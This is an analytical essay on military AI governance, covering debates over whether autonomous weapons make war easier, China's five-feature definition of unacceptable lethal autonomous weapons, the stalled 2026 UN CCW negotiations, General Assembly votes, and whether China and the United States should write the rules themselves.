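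Zhou is not known to have commented on Maven. His podcast interview predates the US-Iran war, and the remark that the South China Morning Post reported in July was about who should write the rules. He did write about the war in *8 Takeaways from the US-Iran War* (Zhou, 2026), where the first two lessons are political. He writes that Trump started the war for selfish reasons at the world's expense, and that military strikes cannot solve a political problem.

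### Easier wars or harder ones?

At the 2019 Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, retired PLA major general Yao Yunzhu said that replacing soldiers with machines could prevent casualties and so make combat more acceptable, but "in the same way it also makes war easier" (Huang, *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*). Some of the articles in Takagi's survey also warn that violent conflicts may become more frequent.

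Yao's argument can be tested with a crude formula. A leader has a reason to attack if p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of winning, V is the value of victory and C is the expected cost. Yao argues that machines lower C because fewer of the attacker's own soldiers die. That is plausible when a strong country attacks a weak one from a distance, but much less so between equals. Ukraine and Russia both have enormous numbers of drones, which have caused most of the casualties in their war.

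Drones can also raise C and lower p if the defender has them. A 2026 CNN report carried by KRDO, an American television station, describes drone defences that would make it difficult for the PLA to cross the strait to Taiwan. If Chinese leaders believe that, they have less reason to try. But such defences also weaken one of Zhou's reasons for trusting China's no-first-use pledge, which is that China wouldn't need nuclear weapons to win a war over Taiwan. In his essay he cites Chinese delegates at semi-official talks in March 2024, who said they were absolutely convinced that China could win a conventional fight.

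Better intelligence could prevent some wars, because countries sometimes go to war when they overestimate p. Shanahan accepts that AI might have some stabilizing effects, such as more reliable early warning and better tools for verifying arms control, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human part in them. The effect of better intelligence depends a lot on what it is about. Evidence that a rival is not preparing to attack calms a crisis, but precise knowledge of where the rival keeps its missile launchers and submarines makes the crisis worse. The side with that knowledge has a reason to strike first, and the rival has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

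The Iran war is also discouraging on this point. The United States had excellent means of finding targets, yet more than two months into the war, CNN found many analysts still puzzled that Washington had not planned for Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz. Software that finds targets quickly can make a leader more confident of winning without helping him predict what the enemy will do next. On balance, Yao's worry looks justified for wars against much weaker countries, while between well-armed rivals the greater danger is probably a crisis that moves too fast.

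Zhou has not answered this question directly in any of his known interviews. He came closest at the end of the Stimson Center podcast in January 2026, just after his forecast about drones. The host, Peter Slezkine, said it would be good news if there were no humans on the battlefield, and hoped that robots would do all the fighting. Slezkine then said they should end on that note, and Zhou thanked him for the interview, probably out of politeness rather than agreement.

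One line in his essay on the Iran war is closer to Yao's argument. Zhou wrote that few people really understand why Trump ordered the attack, but that perhaps it was because seizing President Maduro in Venezuela had been too easy. By that reasoning, machines that make operations easier could also tempt leaders into war, but Zhou was writing about Trump and did not mention AI.

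## Rules for autonomous weapons

Outside the nuclear field, Zhou's view on the rules for military AI is that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should take the lead in writing them and not wait for Europe. He said this at Robin Geiss's Tsinghua lecture in June 2026, according to Yang, who paraphrased his remarks.

Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that "machine warfare is coming" but thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. Geiss wanted governments and industry to turn to more practical talks. One idea was a moratorium, under which countries would temporarily agree not to cross certain technical thresholds set by scientists. Yang gives no example, but one threshold might be a weapon's ability to add new kinds of target to its list after launch. The advantage of a moratorium is that states could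 start it before agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which they have debated for more than a decade.

Geiss wanted the United States and China to discuss the issue, while Zhou wanted them to lead in writing the rules. As Yang reports it, Zhou's remark does not endorse a ban, a treaty or a definition of what the UN calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and it is compatible with either a total ban or hardly any rules.

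Zhou is a little unfair to Europe. He is right that Brussels has no ready-made rules for armies, because the European Union's AI Act leaves out military uses. But the Netherlands has chaired the main UN talks on autonomous weapons, and Austria put forward the 2025 General Assembly resolution on them. In July 2025 Zhou's own centre co-hosted a panel in Beijing where Belgium's ambassador, Bruno Angelet, called for a binding agreement to prohibit fully autonomous weapons (CISS, 2025). He also wanted the United States, China and the EU to work on standards together.

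Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, spoke on the same panel and leaned towards wider participation than Zhou does. She argued for collective international solutions and inclusive rule-making, and warned that a monopoly on AI technology could set off an arms race. China's government also frames arms control as multilateral, most recently in October, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), so leadership by two powers looks like Zhou's own preference.

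### China's five features

China's official position on LAWS is more detailed than anything Zhou has said about them. China set out its position in a July 2022 working paper for the expert group that discusses LAWS under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). China would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The paper lists five features of the unacceptable kind: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution.

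An imaginary drone shows how much this would ban. It carries two kilograms of explosive, and its crew launches it towards a square of land five kilometres across to look for tanks. It selects and attacks a tank without human approval, but the crew can watch it and call it back until the last few seconds. Its software does not change in flight. Under the usual definition, it is an autonomous weapon. The table compares it with China's list, first with its radio link working and then with the link jammed.

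| Feature | Meaning | Drone the crew can recall | Same drone, link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No | Arguably |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions or the target | No | No |
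| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities that humans did not expect | No | No |

The drone has one of the five features while the crew can recall it, and at most three after they lose contact with it. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the drone is always at least two features short of a ban.

China's wording doesn't make it entirely clear whether a weapon must have all five traits to qualify. One can't be enough, since lethality is among them and every rifle is lethal, and the paper gives no smaller combination that would be. Requiring all five is the natural reading, and China would then be giving up very little, because the definition would leave out practically every weapon an army might want. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and commanders have little use for a machine that nobody can stop and that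 may start doing things they did not expect.

China considers a highly autonomous weapon acceptable as long as it always stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time. A drone that keeps searching for targets after its link is cut fails that test, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's rules. This is a serious gap, because jamming is the main reason Russia and Ukraine put such software on drones. Applying the rule for acceptable weapons strictly would require China to give up all such drones, which would be a real sacrifice, and nothing suggests that it intends to do so.

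The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, by contrast uses the broad definition, which covers the imaginary drone both before and after jamming. It does not ban such weapons but calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If these two governments led the rule-making, as Zhou wants, they would first have to agree on which weapons the rules would cover.

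### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The CCW talks have at least produced a text. In 2023 the treaty's members told the expert group to draw up elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair then revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a good enough basis to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

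On 5 September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text defining LAWS, as AFP reported in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Beijing and Washington disagree over that definition. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the expert group's report heavily watered down and says that the United States and Russia had chipped away at it. The 128 states may have been able to agree on a definition in large part because of what they removed.

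The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on binding rules, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to do it in one year.

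The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets to mark them as not agreed. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", though Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what that was. The pro-treaty states kept making concessions overnight. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

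States will now spend two years working out an instrument whose content and legal force are both undecided. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an AP story, describes the result as a softened agreement to extend discussions. Russia and the United States can still veto any binding outcome.

Most accounts of who blocked rules on autonomous weapons don't name China. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as the opponents. China may have been more willing to negotiate, or it may only have had no need to object while others did. It wants to ban only weapons with all five features, so it could appear open to a ban at little risk.

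### How China and the United States vote

The General Assembly has no veto, and its resolutions on LAWS pass by wide margins, but they are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first one in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. China abstained, while Russia and India voted no, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The full Assembly passed another in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) called this support a record.

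The 2025 resolution asked CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The First Committee approved it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign was disappointed that the resolution did not call for negotiations to begin. The full Assembly passed it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. That would be a surprising change, since China abstained and Russia voted no in 2023. Stop Killer Robots does not list either country as a co-sponsor of the committee text, so the entry may be a mistake and is weak evidence of how China voted. In the First Committee's 2026 vote, 163 states were in favour, according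 to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The United States voted against a general resolution on military AI in 2025, after voting for a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the First Committee approved the 2025 resolution that November by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted no. The resolution mostly called for more study and a three-day meeting, but American diplomats said it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

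The other resolution dealt with AI in nuclear command and control, the one area where Zhou has asked for a limit. It called for human control and oversight of these systems, and the Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine opponents, and China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against it. The United States had accepted much the same principle in the Biden–Xi statement a year earlier, though under a different president.

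### The case for two powers, and against it

These votes are awkward for Zhou's proposal because Trump, one of the two leaders it involves, has lately opposed even mild resolutions. But the American objection was to global governance, not to a deal with a single rival. Trump and Xi reached their Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major operations in the same week that the Geneva conference was weakening its text. Washington may accept terms in a private understanding with Beijing that it will not accept in a negotiation among 128 countries. The private understanding may also be easier to accept because nobody has written down what it requires.

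The best argument for Zhou's approach is that rules on a weapon mean little if the countries most able to build it stay outside them. The United States, China and Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The treaty probably still reduced the use of mines, even by some countries that had not signed. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, because they feared a Russian attack and Russia was free to use mines against them. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons that excluded the main military powers could feel the same pressure to leave, and sooner, since drones already matter much more in war than mines do.

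But countries other than China and the United States can also build these weapons. Israel has had the Harpy for decades. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones sent to Libya could attack without a data link to an operator. Russia and Ukraine have been testing drones that find their own targets. Israel, Turkey, Russia and Ukraine all have more recent experience of using such weapons in war than China does, and a deal between Beijing and Washington would not bind them.

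Zhou could answer that the United States and China have some leverage over other producers because they supply chips and components. If both refused to sell parts for weapons that broke the rules, those weapons would be harder to make, but not impossible. Russia has kept getting American chips for its drones despite years of sanctions, and many of the other parts are ordinary consumer goods. China would also have to pressure Russia, its closest major partner, over a weapon that Russia is using in a war.

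Smaller states complain instead that they would have no say. Stop Killer Robots argues that every state has a stake, and the current spread of these weapons supports the point. Deen lists Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and the civil wars in Africa, and none of the people there would be represented under Zhou's proposal. Two large arms producers would also be tempted to forbid only what neither wants to build. China's five features already have roughly that effect.

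Zhou could treat a deal on AI between China and the United States as a first step, as in his plan for nuclear weapons, where the two agree first and others join later. That is a fair reply if the first agreement is open to changes. If the two powers presented a finished text, smaller states would have good reason to prefer a treaty of their own. Løvold thinks states that are serious about rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine treaty did this in the 1990s, when the CCW failed to agree on a ban.

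The hardest problem is that neither power trusts the other and neither can easily check what the other's software does. Two otherwise identical drones may differ only in a setting that determines whether a pilot must confirm each target. A technician can change that setting in a minute, so an inspector's findings could be out of date within hours.

Talks have not come close to addressing this problem. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents would let the two countries explain an accident afterwards, but it would not limit weapons. Yang reports that countries broadly agree on the main principles, and links this claim to an earlier South China Morning Post story about Chinese and American experts agreeing that AI use in defence needs restricting. Experts can agree on this more easily than governments can, because nobody will ask experts to open up weapons for inspection.

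One way around the problem is to write rules about conduct that the other side can see. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Zhou discusses in his book, takes this approach. A captain can see that another ship has come too close or pointed its weapons at him without knowing what is in its computers. China and the United States could agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's crewed ships and aircraft, or not to fly them near the other's forces without a recall link. Each side would notice many violations on its own radar, although it could only infer that a recall link was missing. Zhou is not known to have proposed this for drones, but it suits his experience better than arguing over how to define LAWS.

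Such rules would make an accidental clash in the South China Sea less likely, but they would not protect a soldier or a civilian in Sudan whom a machine has selected as a target. Two powers could plausibly write rules on accidental clashes by themselves, and should probably not wait for the talks in Geneva to produce them. Rules to protect the people these weapons target would have to involve the countries that build the cheaper weapons, and ought to involve the countries where armies use them.
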